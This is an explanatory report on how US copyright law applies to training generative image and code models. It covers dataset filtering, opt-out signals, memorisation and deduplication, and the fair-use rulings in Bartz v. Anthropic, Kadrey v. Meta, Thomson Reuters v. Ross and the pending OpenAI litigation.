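# Copyright and generative image and code models: the open questions about training and the filters companies use

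## How image and code models use copyrighted works

Generative image models, such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, turn a written request into a picture. Code models help write software. When a programmer types the first line of a function or describes it in English, an assistant such as GitHub Copilot proposes the rest. To build both kinds of model, developers gather enormous numbers of pictures or source files that people made, mostly from the public web, and adjust the model until it can produce similar material. Many of these works are under copyright, and most of the owners never gave permission. The finished model also sometimes produces a recognisable film character, or a stretch of somebody's code, close enough to the original that the owner objects.

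### What copyright protects

US copyright is a set of separate rights, and a person can infringe one without infringing the others. Section 106 of the U.S. Code's copyright title, *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, gives the owner the exclusive rights to copy the work, to adapt it into "derivative works" such as a sequel or a toy, and to distribute copies to the public. The owner also has the exclusive right to display the work publicly, including single images from a film.

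Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular form an author gives an idea, so none of these rights covers an idea, a style or a method. Any studio may make a film about a lonely robot, any painter may imitate another's brushwork, and any programmer may use a known method for sorting a list. Courts therefore set aside the unprotected elements of a work before they compare it with another. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, did so strictly in a January 2026 ruling on *Top Gun*, according to IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026).

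Copyright can protect both characters and source code as expression. American courts protect a character separately from the film it appears in if it has consistent and distinctive traits, so a picture of the character in a new pose can infringe even if it isn't traced from an existing drawing. Source code counts as a literary work, but the machine or the task leaves few alternatives for how to write much of any program, and copyright does not cover those parts. A short, ordinary function may have little or no protection.

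To win an infringement claim, a copyright owner must show that the defendant actually copied the work, because independently creating the same thing is not infringement. The owner must also show substantial similarity, the US test of whether the later work takes enough protected expression to infringe. The Ninth Circuit splits this test into two parts, as the law firm Fenwick explained in *Ink-Signed & Sealed*. The extrinsic test compares the works' objective features, the intrinsic test relies on the jury's subjective impression, and the owner must satisfy both.

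The intrinsic test may not last. In the case Fenwick wrote about, a photographer sued over a tattoo of his portrait of Miles Davis and lost before a jury. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict, then vacated that ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, as Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight*. At the hearing in late September 2026, the photographer's counsel asked the judges to abolish the intrinsic test, Law360 reported. Courts have no separate similarity test for generated pictures, so the court's decision will apply to them too.

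Copying that would otherwise infringe is lawful if it is fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying and that courts decide case by case. The statute names four factors, which Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) sets out (the firm represents Meta in one of the AI suits):

1. The purpose and character of the use, and above all whether it is transformative, with a purpose or character different from the original's.
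2. The nature of the work, with more protection for creative works than for factual ones.
3. How much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the four fair use factors together for each use, so a company that copies the same picture for two different purposes may have a good defence for only one of the copies.

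Much of the money at stake comes from statutory damages, which an owner can choose instead of proving an actual loss. *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement* sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. A court may reduce the award to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement, although the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, points out that a proper copyright notice on the work rules out this reduction.

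US law sets statutory damages per work infringed, regardless of how many copies are made. A company that duplicates one drawing across ten thousand machines owes a single award, but one that copies 100,000 separate drawings once each would ordinarily face at least $75 million, and as much as $15 billion if a court found the infringement wilful. Two rules reduce these totals. All the parts of a compilation count as one work, and an owner generally has to have registered the work before the infringement began, which few people do for a picture on a website or a function in a public repository. The AI company Anthropic settled with book authors for $1.5 billion, an estimated $3,000 a book according to Cleary Gottlieb, which is four times the ordinary minimum of $750.

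### How the models learn

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The training software takes a picture with its caption and mixes in random noise, anywhere from a light grain to complete static. If x is the picture and n is the noise, the noisy picture is z = a·x + b·n, where a falls and b rises as the amount of noise increases. The model receives z, the caption and the amount of noise, and estimates n. Its error is the squared difference between n and that estimate. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it produces, so that the error on this picture would be slightly smaller next time. It repeats this process with other pictures, and training may run through billions of examples.

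To generate a picture, the user supplies only the caption. The software starts from pure static, the model estimates the noise in it, and the software removes part of that estimate. A few dozen rounds of this turn the static into a picture. The caption steers every round, because in training the model linked words such as "beach" or "robot" with the shapes that usually accompany them. At no stage does the software open a file of stored pictures. (Some newer image generators build a picture piece by piece instead, much as a code model builds a program.)

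A code model learns to continue a text. The training software cuts each source file into tokens, short units such as a word, part of a name or a bracket, and feeds the model everything up to a certain point. The model then gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "return a +", for instance, the token "b" might get 0.7. The software checks which token the programmer wrote and computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to one and grows quickly as p shrinks. The software adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty. When a programmer later uses the model to write a function, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the function is complete. Companies usually train the model further, for example by rewarding code that passes tests,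 but its basic ability comes from predicting the next token.

In both procedures, a model would score perfectly on a training example only if it restored that exact picture or predicted that exact file. A model has far too few weights to do this for everything in its collection, so it lowers its error mostly by learning general patterns. When a picture or function appears hundreds of times, recalling it exactly also lowers the error. Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce a training example, or a large part of it, nearly unchanged. Researchers have demonstrated it in both image and code models.

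### Two works in the pipeline

Suppose a film studio publishes a poster of one of its characters, a small orange robot with a cracked glass dome and a red scarf, and a programmer publishes a thirty-line function that reads dates in many formats. The function's attribution licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the code as long as the author's name and the licence notice stay with it. Both works are then used to train a model. Copyright law can apply at four points: the collected copy, the training copy, the model and the output.

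A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, finds the poster on a fan site and saves it with its caption. Another downloads the repository that contains the date function. These collected copies are complete and exact, and they are made before training begins. The company needs a licence or a defence such as fair use to copy the poster, and the studio may also argue that the fan site had no right to post it. The function's licence already allows copying, and the copied file still has the notice at the top.

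Some lawsuits focus on how companies obtained copyrighted works. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which tracks AI copyright cases, cites a complaint against Apple in which book authors argue that no later use can excuse the original copying from pirate libraries. It also lists a suit against the chipmaker NVIDIA in which YouTube creators make no infringement claim and rely only on a separate rule against bypassing technical locks. That rule concerns how a company gained access to a work, not what it did with the work afterwards.

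Next the company prepares its training copies. Software shrinks the poster to a standard size and often converts it into a compressed numerical form. It splits the date function into tokens and packs them with tokens from other files into segments of fixed length, so the author's name at the top of the file can end up in a different segment from the code. During training, many machines load these versions into memory, perhaps several times. Each version is arguably another reproduction, and the company usually answers that the copying is fair because its purpose is to teach a model general patterns.

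A company can delete the images and source files it used for training and still sell access to the model's weights or publish them for download. US law defines a copy as a material object from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, directly or with the help of a machine. Copyright owners say that weights fit this definition when the right prompt makes the model reproduce the work. Developers answer that weights record statistics about millions of works and contain none of them. If the owners are right, a company that publishes such weights is distributing copies of the work.

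In the last stage, a user types the robot's name or only describes the dome and the scarf, and the model produces an image. The model may reproduce the poster almost exactly, which is called memorisation. It may instead draw the robot on a beach, in a pose that no training picture showed. That picture copies no single training example, but it can still infringe because the character itself is protected. The model may also draw a different robot in the style of the poster, which the studio can't claim because copyright does not protect a style.

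In the date function example, the output could range from all thirty lines, to new code that uses the same method, to a line or two that any programmer would write. Only the full thirty lines would give the author a promising copyright claim. If they appear without the author's name and notice, the user can't see the licence terms and may break them unknowingly. Programmers have tried to base a separate claim on the missing notices, under a US law against removing copyright management information, meaning the names, notices and licence terms attached to a work. The Ninth Circuit rejected that theory in September 2026, as Mullin (2026) reported in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. The court's reason, in the words of the headline to Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove*, was that Copilot creates new code and not stripped copies.

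### Why one ruling leaves the rest open

The same poster raises a new legal question at each of the four points because each involves a different act and often a different party. One organisation may collect the pictures, another train the model and a third run the website, while a user writes the prompt. A fair use finding covers only the use before the court. In the Anthropic case, according to Cleary Gottlieb, the judge accepted training on books as fair use but refused to clear the permanent library of pirated copies, and that library led to the settlement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that the judge in the authors' litigation against OpenAI issued separate orders on one day in October 2025, one allowing claims about downloads from pirate libraries to proceed and another allowing claims about outputs.

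Lawful training does not make every output lawful. A company that licensed its whole collection could still face a claim over the orange robot if, for instance, a user uploaded the studio's poster and asked for a variation. Filtering outputs also does not settle whether the training was lawful, since a filter that blocked every picture of the robot would do nothing about the copy that the crawler saved years earlier.

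Evidence about a model's output can also affect whether its training counts as fair use. Cleary Gottlieb describes the two fair use rulings of June 2025 as concerning models that do not substantially reproduce their training material, so a copyright owner who can show a court close copies in the output has grounds to ask for a different result on training. Similarly, the US Copyright Office said in its May 2025 guidance, which does not bind courts, that the third fair use factor may favour a developer whose guardrails keep protected material from reaching users.

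### The number of lawsuits

The most recent full count, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* from the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists 139 US suits as of 31 August 2026. The site's map showed 38 in January 2025 and 65 in early December 2025, so the total more than doubled in the following nine months. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright suits that month.

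The figure overstates the number of live disputes about training. The site counts every case filed, even if a court later merges it with another, and its map includes cases that have settled or been dismissed. The site also includes shareholder suits and suits against pirate libraries. More than half of the suits on the December 2025 list (35 of 65) began in federal courts in California, where the Ninth Circuit's law applies.

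Few of the copyright suits over generative AI concern images or code. Of the 38 suits in January 2025, 16 were about books, three about visual works, two about photographs and one about computer programs. Disney has since sued the image generator Midjourney and the Chinese developer MiniMax, and the image library EVOX has sued Stability AI, Google and Midjourney. Both fair use rulings of June 2025 came from cases about books.

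## Choosing and excluding works before training

A developer has the most control over copyrighted works before training starts, when it can exclude a picture by deleting the file. Developers can filter works by licence, honour owners' requests, remove duplicates or buy licensed material. These measures act on files and web addresses rather than on the works and characters that copyright protects. A popular character can appear in thousands of files at thousands of addresses, so each measure misses some of them.

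### Image datasets built from links

The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion pictures with captions. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues explained in *LAION-5B* (2022) how they assembled the list. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the short description that screen readers read aloud to blind users. About 300 small servers then downloaded the pictures. A German photographer later sued LAION, the group behind the dataset, over these downloads. The software discarded captions of fewer than five characters and image files smaller than 5 KB.

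The main filter checked whether each caption matched its picture. CLIP, an OpenAI model, converted each picture and its caption into two lists of numbers. The software then computed the cosine similarity of the lists, which is higher when the picture and caption match better. The team deleted English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pairs.

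None of these filters screened pictures by owner or licence terms. The studio's robot poster would pass if its alt-text was "orange robot with a red scarf", even if the copy came from a fan site. LAION released only links and captions, so each developer who uses the list downloads the pictures and makes new copies.

LAION also published a score for how likely each picture was to have a watermark. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the score in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, using 1,308 random pictures they had checked themselves. At the standard cut-off, it caught 51% of the watermarked pictures, so a developer who relied on it would keep about half of them. Only 34% of the pictures it flagged had a watermark, so the developer would also discard many clean ones.

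The same researchers audited CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion pictures from the same web archive. They estimated that 122 million of its English-captioned pictures have a copyright notice in the caption, the image or the file's metadata. Of the pictures from the 50 largest domains, 60% came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping.

### Licence filters for code

Programmers often put a licence file in their repositories, which makes code easier to sort than pictures. BigCode, an open research collaboration, used these files to build The Stack, a public dataset for training code models. The team began with 137 million GitHub repositories (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, *The Stack*, 2022). Where the owner had not declared a licence on the site, a program scanned the repository for the text of known licences. The team found no licence for more than 80% of the repositories.

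The Stack, a dataset released in 2022 for training code models, included only code under permissive licences, which let anyone copy and change it on light conditions such as keeping the author's name. It excluded code with no detected licence and code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute a modified version to share it on the same terms. About a tenth of the data remained, 3.1 of more than 29 terabytes.

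The date function from the earlier example would pass this filter because its licence is permissive, although it requires attribution. Kocetkov and colleagues told users to respect the licence of every file, but a licence filter can't ensure that a model prints the author's notice when it reproduces the code.

The filter also lets in some restricted code by mistake. The team kept a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence, so a restricted file gets in when a programmer copies it into a permissively licensed project. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a later dataset that reuses The Stack, calls the check a heuristic because a permissively licensed repository can contain outside libraries under other terms.

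The Stack v2 is larger than the first version and has a looser licensing rule. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes it as a mixture of openly licensed and unlicensed work. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) traced its files to their earliest known appearance across nearly all public repositories. They found that the dataset records the wrong origin for some files, which let in code without a permissive licence. The Common Pile, a dataset of openly licensed text and code, includes code from The Stack v2, but only from repositories where every detected licence is open. This stricter rule excludes repositories with mixed licences, but it can't detect a restricted file copied without its licence text.

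In 2022, Kocetkov and colleagues found that filtering training data by licence lowered a model's score on a standard coding test. They trained small models on Python code from which they had removed leaked test problems. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the model trained on permissively licensed code solved 36%, while the model trained on code under any licence or none solved 46%.

BigCode also lets programmers opt out. A search tool called "Am I in The Stack" shows whether a programmer's repositories are in the dataset, and a form lets the programmer request their removal. The team planned to release a new version about every three months, with the requested repositories removed, and required users of the dataset to switch to the latest version. At launch, a request covered only the repositories under the programmer's own username, so copies of the code in other people's projects would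 stay in the dataset. Removal also would not change models already trained on the code.

### How owners opt out

An opt-out is an owner's statement, ideally machine-readable, that developers may not use a work for training. In the European Union, such a statement can have legal force. Most owners who opt out use robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website that names crawlers and lists the pages they may not visit. Two lines in the file can exclude OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, from a whole site.

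Other signals are more specific. A site can attach an X-Robots-Tag to an image file, as *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) explains, or state a reservation in a page's metadata under the TDMRep protocol. With Content Signals, from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, a site can add a line to robots.txt to refuse AI training but still allow search. Registries such as Spawning's collect owners' refusals in one place for developers to check.

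A robots.txt file covers only the site it sits on. A film studio can block crawlers from its own website, but not from a fan site that copied its poster. An owner's pages also often load their pictures from another company's servers. Lee and colleagues found that 46% of the pictures from CommonPool's largest domains were on content delivery networks or website hosts, whose terms may differ from those of the site that displayed the picture. CommonPool and LAION-5B also leave out the address of the page where each picture appeared, so a developer can't go back and check that page's terms.

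Opt-outs can also fail because they come too late. In the same audit, about 314,000 of 1.13 million pictures came from sites that completely blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the block after the crawl. The links stayed in CommonPool, and developers who download the pictures don't identify themselves as CCBot by default, so the block doesn't apply to them. No opt-out signal changes a model that has already been trained.

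### How many sites opt out, and which crawlers comply

Few websites opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. The Czech rate is higher mainly because Shoptet, which hosts online shops, refuses AI training for its customers by default. Without that setting, the rate would be 0.84%. Opt-outs were present on 60% to 95% of a company's sites when the company turned them on by default, but on at most 2.1% when site owners had to turn them on themselves.

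These rates are probably too low, because Lawenda took the list of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. A random sample of all registered Slovak domains gave a rate of 4.30%, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Popular sites opt out far more often. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31% opted out.

A low opt-out rate doesn't mean that the other owners agree to training. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The study also checked more than 1,100 artists' websites. Most were on hosting services that don't let customers edit the file, and fewer than 17% of the artists who could edit it blocked AI crawlers.

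Compliance varies widely between crawlers. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, closed a busy university website to all but eight search-related crawlers for two weeks. They then measured how many of each crawler's requests were for robots.txt itself, the one file it could still read:

| Crawler | Share of requests that complied |
|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 100% |
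| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 100% |
| All AI data scrapers, weighted average | 77% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 2.8% |
| Headless browsers | 1.1% |

People who scrape websites without identifying themselves often use headless browsers, which run without a visible window. A scraper can also be disguised as a permitted crawler. The results come from a single website.

Commercial figures suggest that compliance with robots.txt fell during 2025. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter, and Digiday reported a TollBit figure of 30% for the fourth. TollBit sells bot monitoring and content licensing, so it benefits from concern about scraping. Its totals also include bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question, which may be unrelated to training.

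### Removing duplicates

Deduplication means removing repeated copies from the training data. It lowers the risk of memorisation, which grows with repetition. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI found this while preparing its 2022 image generator. The company gave an earlier model 50,000 captions from the training data and compared each result with the original picture. It found a few hundred true copies, under 1% of the results. Every copied picture had many near-duplicates in the training data, such as the same drawing of a clock showing different times.

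OpenAI sorted the pictures into groups of similar ones and searched for duplicates only within each group, because comparing every picture with every other one would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. In a test with 1,024 groups, this method found 85% of the duplicate pairs. Repeating the search with five different groupings raised the figure to 97%, because a pair separated in one grouping was often together in another.

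Deduplication removed almost a quarter of OpenAI's dataset, and human evaluators slightly preferred the pictures from the model trained on the smaller set. OpenAI repeated the test with 50,000 captions and found no copies, even when it compared each generated picture with the whole training set. If those captions were a random sample, the true rate of copying could still be as high as about 6 in 100,000, or 6,000 pictures in a dataset of 100 million.

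OpenAI's figures are for one model from 2022, so they don't show how often current image generators fail. The company's later *DALL·E 3 System Card* also lists measures that don't involve changing the training data, such as having ChatGPT refuse to write image prompts on some sensitive topics.

Kocetkov and colleagues removed near-duplicate files from The Stack. For each pair of files they compared, they divided the number of distinct words the files shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined, a measure called Jaccard similarity. They treated the files as duplicates if the result was above 0.85. This removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files. The model trained on permissively licensed Python code solved 37% of the test problems after deduplication, up from 27% before, so developers have a reason to deduplicate even if they ignore copyright.

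Deduplication that compares whole files can miss a copied passage. If two programmers paste the same thirty-line date function into otherwise different programs of a thousand lines each, the files share too few words to count as duplicates. Both files stay in the dataset, and the model trains on the function twice.

### Training on licensed pictures

Some developers train on pictures they have permission to use instead of scraped ones. Adobe trained its image generator Firefly mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images, and advertised it as "commercially safe". In April 2024, Bloomberg reported in *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* that the training data included pictures made with rival generators such as Midjourney. According to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*,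 these pictures also came from Adobe Stock and made up about 5% of the total.

Harvard professor Rebecca Tushnet thought the AI-generated pictures probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe, but said they weakened Adobe's claim that Firefly was different from its competitors, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024). A stock licence also covers only the rights the contributor has, so someone who generates a picture of the orange robot and uploads it to a stock library can't license the studio's rights in the character.

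Developers can also train on pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them for free on stated conditions. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes CommonCanvas, a family of image models trained on about 70 million such pictures. Most of the pictures had no usable captions, so the researchers generated captions for them. Human evaluators rated the largest model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, although CommonCanvas's training set was less than 3% of the size of the LAION dataset.

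### Why characters survive filtering

Suppose the studio asks a developer to remove the orange robot from its training data. Deleting every picture that came from the studio's website would leave the copies from fan sites. Deleting pictures whose captions include the robot's name would miss a photograph of the robot on a birthday cake captioned "Leo turns five", or a news photograph of a film premiere with the robot on a banner. An image-recognition program could search for the robot, but even one that found 99% of 100,000 pictures of it would leave 1,000 in the data. Deduplication would not remove those either, because pictures of fan drawings, toys and costumes are different images of the same character.

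Licensed training data can still contain copyrighted characters. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) note in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content that their developers never explicitly trained them on. A model trained only on Creative Commons pictures could learn what Spider-Man looks like from photographs of costumes, toys and theme parks. A photographer can license a picture of a fan dressed as Spider-Man, but the licence doesn't cover the character, whose rights remain with its owner.

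## Whether training is fair use in the United States

Filtering leaves many copyrighted works in the training data, so US developers usually rely on fair use to defend copying them without permission. Three rulings have shaped the argument. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted training language models on books as fair use, but they disagreed about whether authors with better evidence could win such a case. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material.

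In all three cases the judges granted summary judgment, deciding the issue without a trial because the evidence left nothing for a jury to settle. Such rulings depend heavily on the evidence each side has collected.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the training of its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. The company kept the files in a permanent library and chose books from it for training.

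Judge William Alsup considered each kind of copying separately. He found that the training was highly transformative, and therefore fair use, because the model learned from the books to write something different, much as a human writer does. The authors didn't claim that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup noted that such copies would have made it a different case. He also accepted the scanning of purchased books, since each file simply replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned.

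Judge Alsup ruled that fair use did not cover Anthropic's library of pirated books. He reasoned that Anthropic could have bought the books and that it kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. The company therefore faced a trial over damages. The later class action covered more than 482,000 books, so at the statutory rates of $750 to $150,000 per work, a jury could have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion.

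Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on 20 July 2026, rejecting objections that the sum was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). Authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books covered by the settlement (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The judge set aside about $101.5 million, or 7% of the total, for the authors' lawyers (Law360, *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*).

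Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's finding that training was fair use. Other judges may follow his reasoning, but they don't have to. The settlement of $3,000 per book is a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because Anthropic paid it to end piracy claims.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a suit by thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, over Meta's Llama models. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but he gave more weight to its effect on the market and examined three kinds of market harm.

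Tests designed to make Llama reproduce the authors' books produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. Chhabria held that the authors' possible loss of licence fees for training doesn't count as harm when the use is transformative. The harm he took most seriously was market dilution, the theory that a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing works that don't closely copy theirs. He expected dilution to hurt little-known writers of romance or spy novels more than famous authors, whose readers look for them by name.

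Chhabria thought that dilution would often defeat fair use. But the thirteen authors had barely argued it and had no evidence of it, while Meta's expert had found no effect on their sales. Chhabria ruled for Meta but stressed that he had found only that these authors had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful in general. The ruling applies only to those authors, and it left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

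### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which briefly summarize the points of law in a court opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions, but the headnotes are the company's own work. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a non-generative search engine that answered legal questions with existing passages from about ten million opinions.

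In the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves explained how the headnotes got into the training data. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The contractor's writers turned thousands of headnotes into questions. They graded each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. Ross's software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions.

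The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had first left fair use to a jury, but he changed his mind in February 2025. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he examined 2,830 headnotes and found that for 2,243, the memo question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the underlying court opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He then rejected Ross's fair use defence.

The Third Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Ross had run advertisements comparing its product with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. At the hearing, Ross conceded that the two products were "at some level" the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The judges treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing service and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according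 to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

The ruling is the first from a federal appeals court on fair use in AI training, but it may not reach far. It binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, while most of the large AI suits are in California and New York. The judges also stressed that Ross's tool was not generative, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, although lawyers expect to test the reasoning in generative cases. The case also differs from generative ones because headnotes involve little creativity and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner than a general chatbot does, according to Jahner (2026) in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*.

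In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, argued that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. An editor may have few choices of wording when writing a headnote that closely follows the court's own words.

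### The OpenAI litigation

The next major ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by book authors and news publishers, including The New York Times. OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The book authors moved for partial summary judgment a day later.

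The publishers cite how many articles went into training, while OpenAI cites how rarely the plaintiffs' text appeared in its models' output. The publishers say that OpenAI took 10.8 million articles. OpenAI says that a search of 20 million chat logs found only 24 verbatim reproductions. In the authors' case, it says that at most 0.00007% of logs contained text from their books, typically a few dozen words, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

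The publishers filed a 76-page reply on 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also object to retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair use but reproducing fetched pages in answers probably was not. A ruling for OpenAI on training could therefore still leave it liable for its search features.

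Stein had not ruled by 2 November 2026. In March he had approved a briefing schedule with final replies due on 6 November, without setting a hearing date, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

Briefs filed by outside groups and academics contain some of the most developed arguments on both sides of the case. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, defends training as fair use in his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). OpenAI quotes him among its supporters, although he filed in support of neither party. The Copyright Alliance filed in support of the authors and publishers.

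### Whether training is transformative

In each of the three decided cases, the side that won the first and fourth factors won overall:

| Factor | Bartz (training only) | Kadrey | Ross (trial court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and character | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| 2. Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross |
| 3. Amount used | Anthropic | Meta | Ross |
| 4. Effect on the market | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |

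The dispute over the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, centers on a 2023 Supreme Court case, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Warhol had made silkscreen portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2016, his foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and it later argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The Court held that a new meaning wasn't enough, because the foundation and Goldsmith had licensed their images for much the same purpose, to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. When the two purposes overlap and the new use is commercial, the copier needs another justification for copying the work.

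Sag argues that training has a different purpose because the copying does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience. He relies on earlier cases about technology that has to copy works to analyse them. Courts found it fair use for Google to scan millions of books so that people could search them, and for the company iParadigms to store student essays to detect plagiarism. He thinks the same rule applies to training, and that the commercial motive hardly matters when a use is this transformative.

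The Copyright Alliance replies that training isn't transformative and that *Warhol* seriously weakens the decisions OpenAI cites. Google's search tool helped readers find existing books, whereas a generative model produces new text and pictures that people can use in place of existing ones. On this view, a company that copies illustrations to sell illustrations has the same purpose as the illustrators.

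Much depends on how broadly a court describes the purpose of the copying. A developer will say it copied the orange robot poster to learn how shapes relate to words, while the studio will say the developer copied it to make pictures for sale. Both descriptions are accurate, and *Warhol* does not settle which one a court should use. Alsup and Chhabria both ruled after *Warhol* and still chose the developer's description.

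*Ross* weakens the developers' argument that training is transformative because users never see the copied work. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, so the copying communicated none of the editors' expression to a new audience, but Ross still lost. That argument fails if the finished product serves the same purpose as the original. Developers of general chatbots have a stronger argument than Ross did, because their products also translate, explain and write code. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (February 2026) described a developing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. The firm has represented OpenAI, and it wrote this before the Third Circuit ruled.

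Developers often compare training to human learning, as Alsup did. The comparison explains why a model may use general techniques it has picked up from books, since copyright doesn't protect techniques, but it doesn't justify copying whole books to train the model. The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, noted in its May 2025 report that a student can't copy every book in a library just because the purpose is education.

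The source of a training copy can also matter. Alsup analyzed the pirated library as a separate use, while Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they served, which made them easier to defend. Sag agrees with Chhabria that piracy isn't a separate use and would count it under market harm. The Copyright Alliance wants it to weigh heavily against any company that knew its source was illegal. If other judges follow Alsup, a developer could have a lawful model and still owe damages for the pirated files used to train it.

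### The kind of work and the amount copied

The second factor, the nature of the work, helps owners of novels and pictures more than owners of headnotes or software. Courts rarely treat it as decisive. Anthropic and Meta both lost on this factor, but the courts still found that their training was fair use.

On the third factor, the amount used, copyright owners argue that developers copy the whole work. Developers answer that a model can't learn from a picture without processing all of it, and that courts should look at how much of the work reaches the public. Alsup, Chhabria and Bibas all accepted some version of this answer.

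Courts then have to decide how to measure what reaches the public. Researchers can sometimes extract long passages from a language model by repeatedly feeding it the start of a book, but Sag argues that judges should look at outputs under realistic conditions, which makes OpenAI's chat logs important evidence. There were 24 reproductions in 20 million logs, a rate that would produce about 1,200 in a billion conversations. The share is tiny, but a court may not want to ignore that number for a service as popular as ChatGPT.

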